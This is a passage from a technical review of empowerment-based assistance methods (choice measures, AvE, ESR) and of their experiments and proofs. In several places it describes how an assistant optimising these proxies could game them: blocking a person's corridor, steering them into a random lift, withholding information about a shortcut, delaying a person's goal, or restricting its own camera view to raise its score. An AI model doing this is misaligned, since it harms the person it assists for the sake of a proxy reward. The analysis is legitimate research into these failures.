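The entropy of k outcomes is at most log k, which it reaches when all of them are equally likely. Entropic choice therefore never exceeds the logarithm of discrete choice. It also avoids one fault of AvE's variance, because it does not depend on the distance between the exits.

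*Immediate choice* simplifies further. It looks only one step ahead and assumes that every action leads to a different state. The probability of each next state is then just the probability of the action that leads there, which gives

IC(s) = H(π_L(· | s)) = −Σ π_L(a | s) log π_L(a | s)

where π_L is the leader's policy. To compute this, the assistant needs no prediction of what will happen, only the leader's action probabilities. The assumption is reasonable for an agent walking across open ground, where steps in different directions lead to different places. It fails at walls. A person with boxes on all four sides who keeps trying each direction equally often has 2 bits of immediate choice and can't go anywhere.

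Yang and colleagues describe the method as simpler to compute than empowerment because it depends on the other agent's states and not on its actions. This is true of discrete and entropic choice, but immediate choice depends on the agent's actions and leaves out the states they lead to.

### When entropy is the same as empowerment

Mutual information is the difference between two entropies:

I(A ; S⁺ | s) = H(S⁺ | s) − H(S⁺ | A, s)

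Entropic choice keeps the first term and drops the second, the uncertainty about the later state that remains once we know what the leader did. If nothing else in the world is random, that uncertainty is zero, and entropic choice equals effective empowerment.

For horizons longer than one step, A has to be the leader's whole sequence of actions, as in Yang and colleagues' formula. Suppose the leader must walk one step along a passage and then chooses each of four doors equally often. Entropic choice over two steps and the mutual information between the pair of actions and the final room are both 2 bits. But the mutual information between the *first* action and the final room is 0, because the first action is always the same. This last quantity is closer to what ESR measures.

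The table compares the measures over one step.

| Situation | Discrete choice (states) | Entropic choice (bits) | Immediate choice (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four doors to four rooms, used equally | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Same doors, one used 97% of the time | 4 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Four doors to one room, used equally | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Lift with four buttons, used equally, that goes to one of eight floors at random | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

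The person has no influence in the lift, yet every choice measure is at least as high there as it is for four good doors. An assistant that maximised entropic choice would send the person to the lift.

Milder noise also distorts the score. Suppose a draught blows the person through the wrong one of the two doors 10% of the time. If the person chooses the doors equally often, the draught cuts effective empowerment from 1 bit to 0.53, but entropic choice stays at 1 bit, so the assistant would gain nothing by shutting the window to stop the draught. If the person always chooses the north door, effective empowerment is 0 with or without the draught, but the draught raises entropic choice from 0 to 0.47 bits, which would give the assistant a reason to open the window.

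### Why the assistant's own actions have to be in the estimate

Suppose a leader stands in a room of six cells, and a door that only the assistant can open leads to six more. For simplicity, assume the leader is equally likely to end up in any cell it can reach. With the door shut, discrete choice is 6 and entropic choice is 2.58 bits. Opening the door raises these to 12 and 3.58 bits.

Now suppose the assistant has watched this leader many times, with the door open on half the occasions, and estimates the leader's choice from all the records together. It gets a count of 12 and an entropy of 3.40 bits whatever it does. Opening the door doesn't change the reward, so training doesn't teach the assistant to open it. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore condition the estimate on the assistant's actions, comparing what the leader can reach under different assistant actions.

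Conditioning can also remove randomness that comes from the assistant. If the assistant opens and shuts the door at random, the pooled estimate counts the resulting variety as the leader's, even though the assistant produced it. Holding the assistant's actual moves fixed removes this variety, but holding only its *policy* fixed does not, because a random policy still produces varied results. In the lander game, for example, an assistant that replaces all the player's commands with coin flips leaves both landing sites reachable. Given the policy, discrete choice is still 2 and entropic choice is still 1 bit. Given the particular coin flips, only one site is possible and entropic choice is 0.

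Yang and colleagues raise a similar objection to measures of side effects based on which states remain accessible. A state can stay accessible entirely because of other agents or outside forces, so a measure of access would not detect that a person's own actions had lost their influence. They use mutual information for that reason.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses empowerment rather than a choice measure. Its altruistic agent instead assumes that all the other agents' actions are zero, and picks the action that would leave one particular agent with the most empowerment. It aims to increase that agent's empowerment itself, whereas the transfer term in the dungeon game rewarded influence over the other agent. Assuming zero actions simplifies the calculation but can hide the value of cooperation. If a gate opens only when two assistants push it together,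 each would calculate that pushing achieves nothing.

### Estimating choice by watching

AvE has to restart a simulator from the current state, but Franzmeyer and colleagues describe in an appendix how an assistant can estimate choice from transitions it has observed. The assistant records the leader's state and then records it again n steps later. For discrete choice, it counts the different later states that followed from the same starting state. For entropic choice, it calculates the entropy of their frequencies. If a leader ended up in one room 10 times out of 20 and in two others 5 times each, discrete choice is 3 and entropic choice is 1.5 bits.

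Conditioning increases the number of records needed. An assistant with five possible moves has 125 different sequences of three moves. If the leader can be in any of 30 cells, there are 3,750 combinations, and collecting 20 records of each would require 75,000 records. A learned model can reduce this number by sharing records between similar situations, but its estimates then depend on which situations it treats as similar.

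Small samples also bias the result downwards. With only four records of a leader who uses four doors equally often, the entropy of the observed frequencies averages 1.32 bits instead of 2, because the records usually omit at least one door. Situations that the assistant has rarely seen therefore tend to seem to offer less choice, and an assistant that trusted these figures would steer the leader towards situations it has seen more often. Discrete choice has the same bias, and a single error in the records affects it more because one misread position adds a whole state.

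### Doors and dead ends

Franzmeyer and colleagues first tested the idea on two small grids. In one, a door separates the leader from its goal and stays open only while the assistant stands on a switch. In the other, the goal is in a dead end and the assistant can help by keeping out of the way. They varied the horizon and the discount factor.

The assistant walked to the switch and held the door open when it had a long horizon and the higher discount factor, but it did not help when it had a short horizon and the lower discount factor. The horizon matters because an assistant that looks one step ahead sees a difference between an open and a shut door only when the leader is right beside the door. The discount factor matters because the assistant has to walk to the switch before it gains anything. A gain three steps away keeps 34% of its value at a discount factor of 0.7, but only 0.1% at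 a discount factor of 0.1.

The dead end produced a worse failure. With a short horizon and the higher discount factor, the assistant blocked the passage to the leader's goal. To see why, suppose a three-cell corridor leads off the middle of one side of a five-by-five room, and the leader can move in four directions or stand still. In one step, the leader can reach five states from the middle of the room but only two from the end of the corridor. An assistant with a one-step horizon will therefore try to keep the leader out of the corridor, and the most reliable way is to stand in the entrance.

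With a horizon of twelve steps, the leader can reach all 28 cells from either place, because it has time to walk back out of the corridor. Blocking the corridor now puts three cells out of the leader's reach, so the assistant has a reason to stay clear. Discrete and entropic choice led to the same behaviour in these grids, which suggests that the horizon mattered more than whether choice was measured by a count or an entropy.

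The baseline, AvE, gave mixed results, perhaps because its rollouts credit the assistant with its own freedom of movement. The comparison favours the choice measures, but by less than it first appears, because they also needed suitable settings. A designer who tries several horizons and keeps the one with which the assistant opens the door has used the leader's goal, even though the reward does not. If a person's goals were unknown, the designer could not check the horizon this way, and an assistant with too short a horizon might stand in the corridor without any score showing that this was wrong.

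### Foraging and tag

For larger tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice, which takes much less computation. In level-based foraging, agents move around a grid and collect food. Each agent and each item has a level, and agents can pick up an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. A leader with a low level therefore needs a partner to collect some of the food.

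The leader earned far more reward in a scenario that gave it much immediate choice than in one that gave it little. The method requires reward to increase with choice, but two scenarios can't establish how closely they are related.

Such a relation could arise, for example, if a leader gets stuck. Suppose it stands beside an item that is too heavy for it and tries to lift it 99% of the time. Its policy there has almost no entropy. If a partner arrives and they collect the item, the leader can set off for any of several others, so the entropy of its policy rises because it received the help it needed.

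The stronger evidence is that an assistant trained on immediate choice alone did nearly as well as one trained with supervision, on the leader's actual reward. This is a good result because an assistant helping a stranger wouldn't know that reward.

In the game of tag, adversaries chase the leader, and the assistants have to protect it. Here the assistants trained on immediate choice did better than the supervised ones. The supervised assistants must not have learned to maximise the leader's own reward, since no assistant can beat one that has maximised it. The result is therefore not evidence that choice is a better definition of success than that reward. A plausible reason for the difference is that the leader is caught only occasionally, so the reward gives an assistant little information about which of its moves mattered. The leader's entropy changes at every step, and it falls as soon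 as the adversaries leave only one direction to run in, well before anyone catches the leader.

Apart from a resource task in an appendix, these tests all involve movement through space, which suits immediate choice because different actions usually lead to different places. In a text editor or a kitchen, many actions have the same result and others have no effect, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the measure would work there.

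### Reading choice from the leader's policy

In the foraging and tag experiments, the assistant's reward was computed from the entropy of the leader's policy. The leader was a program that assigned a probability to every action, so the training procedure could calculate the entropy directly, without estimating it. The experiments therefore test whether raising immediate choice helps a leader, but not whether an assistant could measure a person's immediate choice well enough to raise it.

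When the other agent is a person, the assistant sees only one action at a time. A person who steps north might always go north there, which gives 0 bits of immediate choice, or might pick one of four directions at random, which gives 2 bits. To tell these cases apart, the assistant needs many observations in similar situations or a model of how people choose. Using immediate choice therefore removes the need to predict the world, but makes the whole reward depend on the model of the human.

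A more basic problem is that the entropy of someone's policy also measures how undecided they are. A person who follows the noisily rational model and faces two routes, each worth 1, chooses them equally often and has 1 bit of immediate choice. If the assistant cleared a shortcut that made the left-hand route worth 5, the person would go left 98% of the time, and immediate choice would fall to 0.13 bits. The person would be better off and would have lost nothing, but the assistant's immediate reward would fall by 0.87 bits. If the shortcut were already clear, the assistant could gain the same amount by blocking it. Later rewards might outweigh this if the shortcut brought the person sooner to places with more choice, but the measure doesn't guarantee that they would.

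Immediate choice falls only if the person knows about the shortcut, so the assistant also has a reason not to mention it. The door with a six-digit keypad is an extreme case. Someone who doesn't know the code and guesses at random among a million has 19.9 bits of immediate choice. Someone who knows it, and enters it half the time and walks away otherwise, has 1 bit. Yet the person who knows the code has more effective empowerment. Nearly every code leaves the door shut, so the keypad breaks the assumption that different actions lead to different states. But immediate choice also fell in the example with two routes, which need not break that assumption.

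If the two routes lead to different places, entropic choice has the same problem, because it also depends on how often the person takes each one. Discrete choice avoids the problem, since the person can still reach both places and the count stays at 2. But clearing the shortcut, though an improvement, doesn't raise the count either, so an assistant maximising the count would have no reason to do it.

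A program that has learned to always pick its best action would have zero immediate choice in every state, so an assistant could learn nothing from it. The method needs a leader whose policy keeps some randomness, spread over actions that are about equally good. In tag, a leader with many directions to run in is usually also safe, so the game can't distinguish a leader with more good options from one that is less sure which option is best.

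## How do contrastive successor representations estimate a human's influence?

ESR, the method from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, estimates a person's influence from records of what they do and where things end up some time later, so the assistant doesn't need access to their action probabilities. It compares two predictions of the future, one that takes into account what the person just did and one that doesn't. The more the action improves the prediction, the more influence the person had, and if there is no improvement, the action made no difference.

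### A future drawn at random

AvE and the choice measures look a fixed number of steps ahead. ESR draws the number of steps at random for each record, from a geometric distribution:

P(K = k) = (1 − γ) γᵏ⁻¹, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the future state is the very next one 10% of the time and the one after that 9% of the time. It is more than ten steps away 35% of the time. (Some papers start at k = 0, so that the present state can count as its own future.)

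In 1993, Peter Dayan introduced the successor representation, which describes a state by what tends to follow it. In its simplest form, it is a table that lists, for each state, how much time the agent will go on to spend in every other state, with later visits counting for less. A maze of 25 cells needs a table of 25 rows and 25 columns. But a five-by-five grid containing one person and ten identical boxes has about 49 million states, too many for such a table. ESR replaces each row with a short list of numbers that a neural network computes.

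The discount factor γ affects what counts as influence. Suppose a person picks one of two rooms at random at every step. They fully control where they will be next. But with γ at 0.9, their current choice matches the sampled future only 55% of the time, because they have usually chosen again by then. The mutual information between the choice and the sampled future is then 0.007 bits, compared with 0.19 bits when γ is 0.5. ESR therefore assigns the most influence to actions with lasting effects, such as going through a door and staying on the other side.

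*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) measures the influence of a *skill* instead, a way of behaving that the agent keeps up until the future state arrives. In the same hallway, the skills "always left" and "always right" would give close to 1 bit. This works for an artificial agent that knows which skill it is carrying out, but an assistant watching a person sees only the person's individual steps.

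### Three representations and one loss

ESR trains three networks, each of which turns its input into a list of 100 numbers:

- φ(s, a_R, a_H) represents the state, the robot's action and the human's action.
- φ′(s, a_R) represents the state and the robot's action only.
- ψ(g) represents a future state g.

We score how well a starting point fits a future by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This is their inner product, written φ·ψ. A high score means the future is likely from that starting point.

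The networks learn by contrast. Take a batch of N records, where xᵢ is the starting point of record i and gᵢ is the future that really followed it. Let f(x, g) be the score. Training maximises

Σᵢ [ log( exp f(xᵢ, gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(xᵢ, gⱼ) ) + log( exp f(xᵢ, gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(xⱼ, gᵢ) ) ]

The left-hand fraction is the probability, based on the scores, of picking the real future of record i from all N futures in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability of picking the starting point that led to a given future. Researchers call the left-hand half InfoNCE and the whole expression symmetrised InfoNCE. ESR applies the whole expression once with φ and once with φ′, using the same ψ both times.

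### Why the scores become log probability ratios

Start with the left-hand fraction. One of the N futures came from P(g | x), the distribution of futures after starting point x. The others belong to unrelated records, so they follow P(g), the distribution of futures in general. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a given candidate is the real one is proportional to P(g | x) / P(g). The scores reproduce this chance exactly when

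f(x, g) = log [P(g | x) / P(g)] + c(x)

The offset c(x) can take any value without affecting the result, because adding the same amount to all the scores for one starting point multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

The same reasoning applied to the right-hand fraction gives

f(x, g) = log [P(x | g) / P(x)] + d(g)

Bayes' rule also makes the two ratios equal. So if the scores are optimal for both fractions, c(x) must equal d(g) for every starting point x and every future g that can follow it. The offset is therefore a single constant, as long as overlapping futures link all the starting points together. *Learning Temporal Distances* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) states this result for large batches without proving it.

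For example, in a batch of two, if each real pairing scores 2 and each mismatched one scores 0, every fraction is e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88. Adding 5 to both scores for the first starting point leaves its left-hand fraction at 0.88. But for the second future, the wrong starting point now scores 5 and the correct one scores 2, so the right-hand fraction falls to 0.05. Training on both fractions would quickly remove the added 5, whereas training on the left-hand fraction alone would leave it in place.

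### What a varying offset would do

The assistant's reward is the difference between two of these scores. If the offsets varied from state to state, the reward would vary with them, and the assistant would pursue a higher offset just as it pursues greater influence for the person. For example, if the offset were 1 bit higher wherever boxes shut the person in, the assistant could be rewarded for shutting them in.

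Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues described this problem before ESR, in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They train an agent to reach goals by choosing the action whose score with the goal is highest. One-sided InfoNCE leaves an offset in the score that can depend on the action, so the highest-scoring action may not be the one most likely to reach the goal. They add a small penalty that makes the offset depend less on the action. ESR takes its inner product and geometric sampling from this line of work.

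The offset can also be measured and subtracted. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) does this by averaging exp f(x, g) over many random futures and subtracting the logarithm of the result:

f(x, g) − log E[exp f(x, g′)], where g′ follows P(g′)

At the optimum, the average equals exp c(x) because the ratio P(g′ | x) / P(g′) averages to 1, so the correction removes exactly c(x). *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (2023) also estimates the offset from mismatched pairs. Applied to ESR's two scores, this correction would remove even the constant that the symmetrised loss leaves.

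### Subtracting one score from the other

At the optimum, the two scores for a future g are

φ(s, a_R, a_H)·ψ(g) = log [P(g | s, a_R, a_H) / P(g)] − log C₁

φ′(s, a_R)·ψ(g) = log [P(g | s, a_R) / P(g)] − log C₂

Here C₁ and C₂ are the unknown constants. Both lines contain P(g), so it cancels when we subtract:

(φ − φ′)·ψ(g) = log [P(g | s, a_R, a_H) / P(g | s, a_R)] + log(C₂ / C₁)

The remaining log ratio compares how likely the future was given the person's action with how likely it was without knowing that action. Its average over the person's actions and the futures that follow is the mutual information I(A_H ; S⁺ | s, a_R), which is effective empowerment for one step, with the robot's action held fixed. ESR only has to learn ratios, so it avoids estimating the probability of any particular future, which would be very hard when a state is a whole image.

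Myers and colleagues say that the constant log(C₂ / C₁) doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to every reward cannot change which policy is best. This is true if all episodes last equally long. If an episode ended when the person reached their goal, a positive constant would reward the assistant for delaying the person. With γ at 0.9, a constant of 0.1 bits adds up to 0.65 bits over ten steps and 0.88 over twenty. The exact reward also has some of this effect, because mutual information is never negative and a longer episode has more steps over which to add it up.

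### Left or right

Consider a person who goes left or right with equal probability and ends up where they intended 90% of the time. Each side is then equally likely overall, so P(g | s, a_R) is 0.5. When the person goes left and ends up on the left, the reward is

log₂(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits

When they go left but end up on the right, it is

log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ −2.32 bits

The average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits. This equals the capacity of the two draughty doors because the person already uses both directions equally.

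The two scores also depend on how common each place is in the records. If 20% of all futures in the records are on the left, the score is log₂(0.9 / 0.2) ≈ 2.17 with the person's action and log₂(0.5 / 0.2) ≈ 1.32 without it. The difference is still 0.85, as it would be for any other percentage.

If boxes block both ways, the person stays put whatever they try. The probability of staying put is 1 whether or not we know the action, so the reward is log₂ 1 = 0.

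Noise alone earns nothing either: in the lift that goes to a random floor, the reward is 0 whichever button the person presses.

Individual rewards are noisy, however. In the left-right example, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.95 bits, nearly twice their average, so estimating the average with a standard error of 0.1 bits would take about 90 rewards. The reinforcement learning has to average out this noise while the estimates themselves are still changing.

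### The training loop

Training starts with random networks and an empty store of experience, and repeats four steps:

1. The human and the assistant act together for an episode. The program stores each state and both agents' actions.
2. From the store, the program draws a batch of starting points and picks a future for each one, a geometrically distributed number of steps later.
3. It adjusts φ, φ′ and ψ to improve the contrastive objective.
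4. It computes the reward (φ − φ′)·ψ(g) and updates the assistant's policy by reinforcement learning.

The learning algorithm is soft actor-critic in the paper's main text but soft Q-learning in an appendix. These related algorithms both reward an agent for keeping its own choices somewhat random.

The representations and the assistant's policy have to be updated repeatedly because each depends on the other. Once the assistant learns to clear a path, the person's steps lead to new places, which the old representations don't describe. In the early rounds, the networks can barely distinguish real futures from mismatched ones, so the reward is mostly noise. In a grid with boxes, Myers and colleagues found that the estimated mutual information soon became positive and stayed so. The rise is more informative than the sign because an unknown constant can shift the whole curve.

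### What happened when they changed the method

The definition of effective empowerment in section 2 doesn't include the robot's current action, so φ and φ′ don't strictly need it as an input. When Myers and colleagues left it out, the assistant learned less well, especially in grids with more boxes. They suggest that including the action makes real futures easier to recognise and so reduces noise in the estimate. For example, if the robot has just pushed a box to the left, the box's new position is partly unpredictable for a network that doesn't receive the action as input.

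Including the robot's action also changes what the method measures. For example, a robot might either pass on the person's left or right command or reverse it, choosing at random each time. The mutual information between the command and the outcome is 0 bits without knowledge of the robot's action, but 1 bit with it, because the command then determines the outcome. ESR uses the 1-bit figure, so in a single step this robot would get the same reward as one that always obeyed, even though the person, who has to choose before finding out what the robot did, would have no usable control. In general, if the person and the robot choose independently in each state, conditioning on the robot's action can raise the estimate but never lower it.

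Myers and colleagues also tested a greedy assistant by setting the discount factor in the reinforcement learning to 0, so that it took whichever action gave the most empowerment immediately. It did far worse than the standard assistant, which used a discount factor of 0.9. As with the door and the switch, the person may gain nothing until the assistant has made several moves, and a greedy assistant gives that later gain no value.

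They also tried to remove the noise that comes from sampling a single future. If the representations ψ(g) of all the futures in the data follow a standard bell curve in each of their 100 dimensions, the average reward has an exact formula:

C₁ exp(½‖φ‖²) (φ − φ′)·φ

Here ‖φ‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in φ. This version worked less well in practice, which Myers and colleagues attribute to the additional structure it requires the representations to have.

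The algebra suggests two more specific reasons. The first is that the formula uses an exponential, so if ‖φ‖² is 12 in one state and 10 in another, it multiplies the reward in the first state by an extra factor of 2.7, even if the person has equal influence in both. The second is that its assumptions contradict each other. The formula assumes that the futures following each of the person's actions form a bell curve of fixed width, centred on φ. If we don't know the action, the futures should form a mixture of these curves, but the formula treats them as one bell curve of the same width. That can only be true if all the curves coincide, which would mean the person has no influence, so the formula is an approximation for anyone whose actions affect the future.

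### What ESR needs and what it avoids

Unlike AvE, ESR doesn't need a simulator that can restart from any state or a model of how the world works. It also doesn't need a guess at the person's reward or a formula for their policy, since the records already reflect that policy.

The method needs to observe the person's actions. In a video game these are key presses, but in a kitchen the assistant would have to decide from a camera image whether a person reaching towards a shelf was taking a plate, putting one back or steadying themselves. Myers and colleagues list this requirement as one of the method's main limitations and leave inferring actions to future work.

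The method also assumes that the human and the assistant share one description of the state. If the state is instead what the assistant's camera shows, the assistant can raise its score by choosing where to look. A robot watching a light switch would see the person's presses and their effects clearly, so it would score higher than a robot facing a busy street, even though the person has the same influence in both cases. The paper warns of this kind of reward hacking when an agent can restrict its own observations.

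Finally, the assistant learns on-policy, by trial and error alongside the human. This is easy when the human is a program, as in the experiments, which used simulated games and no real people. Each training run took 5 to 10 hours on a graphics processor. A real person would have to put up with an untrained assistant while it learned, and might change their habits in response.

Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, drop the need for fresh experience. Their method uses a recursion that they credit to Dayan:

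P(s⁺ | s, a) = (1 − γ) · 1[s⁺ = s] + γ · average of P(s⁺ | s′)

Here 1[s⁺ = s] is 1 if the future state is the present one and 0 otherwise, and s′ is the next state. Because the recursion needs only single steps, a program can combine recorded steps to estimate the futures a policy would produce, even if nobody followed that policy when the data were collected. ESR takes future states directly from recorded trajectories, so they always reflect the policies followed during recording. The recursion might let an assistant reuse old recordings, but Garg and colleagues test it only on single agents exploring for themselves.

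### How accurate is the estimate?

The best check of this idea comes from *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), which subtracts two contrastive scores to measure how much influence a language model has in a text environment. It uses a small grid and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with 81 possible positions with four disks. Both are simple enough to calculate each state's true effective empowerment from the observed frequencies.

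Ranking states by the estimate gave an order close to the true one, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. An agent shut in by fixed boxes scored lowest, one with an open route scored higher, and one that could push the boxes scored highest. The learned estimate also stayed accurate when the researchers described the same position in different words, whereas direct counting made much larger errors because it treated each wording as a new state.

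A rank correlation doesn't show that the values are right. Song and colleagues use one-sided InfoNCE, and they acknowledge that the leftover offsets can depend on the observation and the action. An offset cancels out of the fraction in the loss however many terms the sum contains, so the loss gives no reason for the offsets to vanish as the number of comparisons grows, although Song and colleagues expect them to. The good correlations suggest that the offsets did little harm in these small environments.

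The evidence from larger environments is weaker. As a baseline, Garg and colleagues built a contrastive estimator much like ESR's and trained it on fixed recordings of a simulated robot. Its loss classifies each pairing separately as real or mismatched, so both scores include the same constant, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. They then trained another network to predict the average difference from the state alone, which reduces the noise from single samples. The resulting maps were reasonable but noisy, and captured only the coarser trends. Garg and colleagues judged them by eye, because nobody can calculate the true values in such environments. The other three methods they adapted for comparison did worse, and one gave practically unbounded estimates.

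An estimate computed directly from the InfoNCE loss can instead be too low, because it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is 8 bits for a batch of 256.

Much of the later work with contrastive estimators concerns agents that increase their own empowerment. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), for example, trains one policy to carry out distinguishable skills and uses the result to estimate how much control each state offers. A second policy then moves the agent to states with high estimates. For assistants that write text, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* uses a language model's probabilities instead of contrastive representations.

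## Does more empowerment mean that the human does better?

An accurate estimate of a person's empowerment is useful only if raising their empowerment leaves them better off. Researchers have made two main formal arguments that it does. One is that keeping options open suits most goals, and the other is that a person's effective empowerment sets a minimum for their average reward.

### Options and most reward functions

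Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* that, under a symmetry condition, most reward functions favour the action that keeps more options open. Suppose a hall has two one-way doors. The left door leads to a study, where the person then stays. The right door leads to a lounge, where the person can stay or go on to a garden from which they can't return.

The symmetry condition is that the right side contains a copy of the left. Here it does, because swapping the study and the lounge turns everything the person could do by going left into something they could do by going right. The person must also have no other way of getting from the hall to these places.

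"Most" here refers to the ways of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. For any reward function, going right is optimal in at least as many of these shuffled versions as going left. If the rewards for the three places are 1, 2 and 3 per step, there are six ways to assign them, and with a discount factor of 0.9 going right is best in four.

In the other two cases, the study is worth 3. If the person wants to use the study, going right is a mistake, even though a shuffled version of their reward function would favour the lounge. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions may be more likely than others in practice. If the right-hand door led to a boiler room and a broom cupboard, the count would still be four to two, but few people would go that way.

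The copy is essential, because having more states isn't enough. Suppose the right-hand door led instead to a tram that circles through five rooms and that the person can never leave. If five of the six rooms are worth 1 and the other is worth 0, going left is best in five of the six versions, even though the right side has five times as many rooms.

Franzmeyer and colleagues cite the theorem to support their choice measures, but acknowledge that it guarantees nothing about any one agent. If an assistant can add an option without making anything else worse, the theorem isn't needed to justify doing so, since a person who chooses optimally can ignore the new option. But if the assistant can hold only one of the two doors open, choosing the right-hand door means guessing what the person wants.

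Empowerment also differs from the theorem in that it depends on which places a person can reach at a given step, while the theorem compares whole courses of action. Suppose a person goes to one of two cafés and then to one of two cinemas. In one town each café leads to a different cinema, and in another each café leads to both. The person can reach two places at each step in either town, so empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon, but the second town offers four combinations instead of two. Turner and colleagues use a similar example to argue for measuring power as average optimal reward across many goals.

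Their theorem also assumes that people act optimally. They point out that some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but that this doesn't give you the power to win.

### A bound that does not rank

Ji and colleagues prove a more direct link for the capacity in worlds with finitely many states. They draw each state's reward independently from a bell curve with mean zero, and the agent picks its best skill once it knows the rewards. If the states have equal weight in the distribution of rewards, the average reward is at least about half the mutual information between skill and future state, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

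The result is a lower bound, so a state with more empowerment can still be worse for the person. Suppose one hall gives the person reliable access to either of two rooms. A second hall has three doors, and each leads to the intended room 80% of the time and to each of the other two rooms 10% of the time. The person's empowerment is 1 bit in the first hall and 0.66 bits in the second. But if each room's value is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, a person who picks the best door gets an average of 0.56 in the first hall and 0.59 in the second.

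In continuous space, more empowerment may not help the person at all. A person who can put a cup down at any of 1,000 distinguishable points within a millimetre has about 10 bits of empowerment, but hardly cares which point they use. The variance that AvE uses would be close to zero here because the points are so close together. Ji and colleagues also show that if rewards favour some states over others, empowerment can be arbitrarily large while the benefit is close to zero.

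### The theorem behind ESR

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* relates effective empowerment to reward in its Theorem 3.1:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

E is the discounted sum of mutual information in nats, and J is the human's total reward, averaged over possible reward functions. The human follows the noisily rational model from section 1, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value). They act at random when β = 0 and almost always take the best action when β is large.

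The theorem assumes that the human's reward function divides a fixed total among the states, with every division equally likely. It also assumes that the human can reach every state and that the discount factor γ is close to 1.

Rearranged, the theorem guarantees a reward of at least (e/β)√E. If E is 0.1 nats, the guarantee is 0.86 for β = 1, 0.086 for β = 10 and 0.0086 for β = 100. The guarantee weakens as people become more rational because rational people act decisively even when little is at stake. At β = 100, someone choosing between two rooms whose values differ by 0.05 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. Their choice is informative, but they gain little from it.

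The proof uses three lemmas.

By Lemma B.1, when γ is close to 1, a person's actions carry no more information about the far future than about their reward function. The sampled future state is so far away that the direct effects of the current action have worn off, and the action is therefore informative about that state only through what it reveals about the reward. If someone steps left today, the step won't affect where they are next year, but it suggests that they like the left-hand room and will often be there.

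In this limit, the mutual information measures prediction, not control. It would be zero if the assistant already knew the person's reward function, no matter how much the person could do.

The lemma also requires that the person can get back from every state, not just reach every state from the start. Someone who chooses at random among four one-way doors has 2 bits of influence over where they end up, but their choice reveals nothing about what they want. So the argument excludes irreversible events, which are often where help matters most.

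Lemma B.2 correctly states that if k options have values between 0 and 1, the entropy of the person's choice is at least log k − (β/e)². The entropy's shortfall from log k grows with β at a rate of β times the variance of the values. That variance is at most ¼, so the shortfall is at most β²/8, which is less than (β/e)².

Lemma B.3 uses this to limit how much a sequence of actions reveals about the reward, but two of its steps don't work as written. The first bounds the entropy of K actions by log(K|A|), where |A| is the number of available actions. The correct maximum is K log|A|, because there are |A|ᴷ possible sequences. For ten steps with four actions, that is 20 bits instead of 5.3. This could be repaired if the person chose whole sequences at once by the exponential rule, but in the paper they choose step by step.

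The other problem is more serious. Lemma B.2 depends on the range of the values, but Lemma B.3 replaces the range with the average gain over a random action, which is smaller. Suppose a person with β = 1 is equally likely to want either of two rooms, and the room they want is worth 1 while the other is worth 0. They choose the right one 73% of the time, so their choice gives 0.111 nats of information about what they want. Their average gain over a random choice is 0.231, so by Lemma B.3 the maximum would be (0.231/e)², or 0.007 nats. Even if we use their whole average reward of 0.731, as the final version of the lemma does, the maximum is 0.072 nats, which is still below 0.111.

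The theorem then combines the lemmas using the chain rule, which adds up what successive actions reveal about one fixed quantity. The appendix defines the future state once, counting from the start, but ESR's training objective draws a new future at every step, so the chain rule doesn't cover it. If the future were always the next step, ten free choices between two rooms would add up to 10 bits, but a single state with two possible values can carry at most 1 bit. The proof also replaces a sum over infinitely many steps with a fixed number of actions, without justifying the change.

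### Testing the conclusion

The theorem may be true even though its proof is flawed, so we can test it on a simple case. Suppose a person can move to either of two rooms at every step. Myers and colleagues state that the rewards average zero and that their total lies between 0 and 1, but the printed formula for the rewards gives neither result, so we can try both the scale they describe and the one the formula gives.

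On either scale, the total reward can vary by at most 1, so with γ = 0.99 a single step changes it by at most about 0.01. With β = 1, the person then chooses the better room at most 50.25% of the time, which is almost random. Their choice becomes completely random in the limit as γ approaches 1.

The objective E is about 0.005 nats here, so √E is 0.07. If rewards average zero, J is about 0.0008 and the right-hand side is 0.0003, so the theorem is false, and the mismatch gets worse as γ approaches 1. If the total reward runs from 0 to 1, the right-hand side is about 0.18 and the inequality holds, but only because someone wandering at random already gets half the available reward. It therefore isn't evidence that empowerment helped the human.

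A weaker result does hold for a single decision:

I(R ; A) ≤ β × (average gain over a random action)

Here R is the reward function and A is the action. In the example of the two rooms worth 1 and 0, the inequality holds, since 0.111 ≤ 0.231. So if someone's actions reveal a lot about their goal, they must be gaining something from those actions, although the guaranteed gain again shrinks as β grows. However, ESR measures information about the future, not about the goal. For example, a random choice among four one-way doors gives 2 bits of information about the future but none about the goal.

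These gaps matter beyond ESR, because Song and colleagues adapt the theorem to language-model agents under similar assumptions.

### Goals that use up options

Du and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant can go wrong when the goal is inside a tunnel. A person at the far end can only go back or stay put, as in the dead end in section 4, so their empowerment over one step is 1 bit, less than in the open. An assistant that looks one step ahead therefore has a reason to keep them out of the tunnel.

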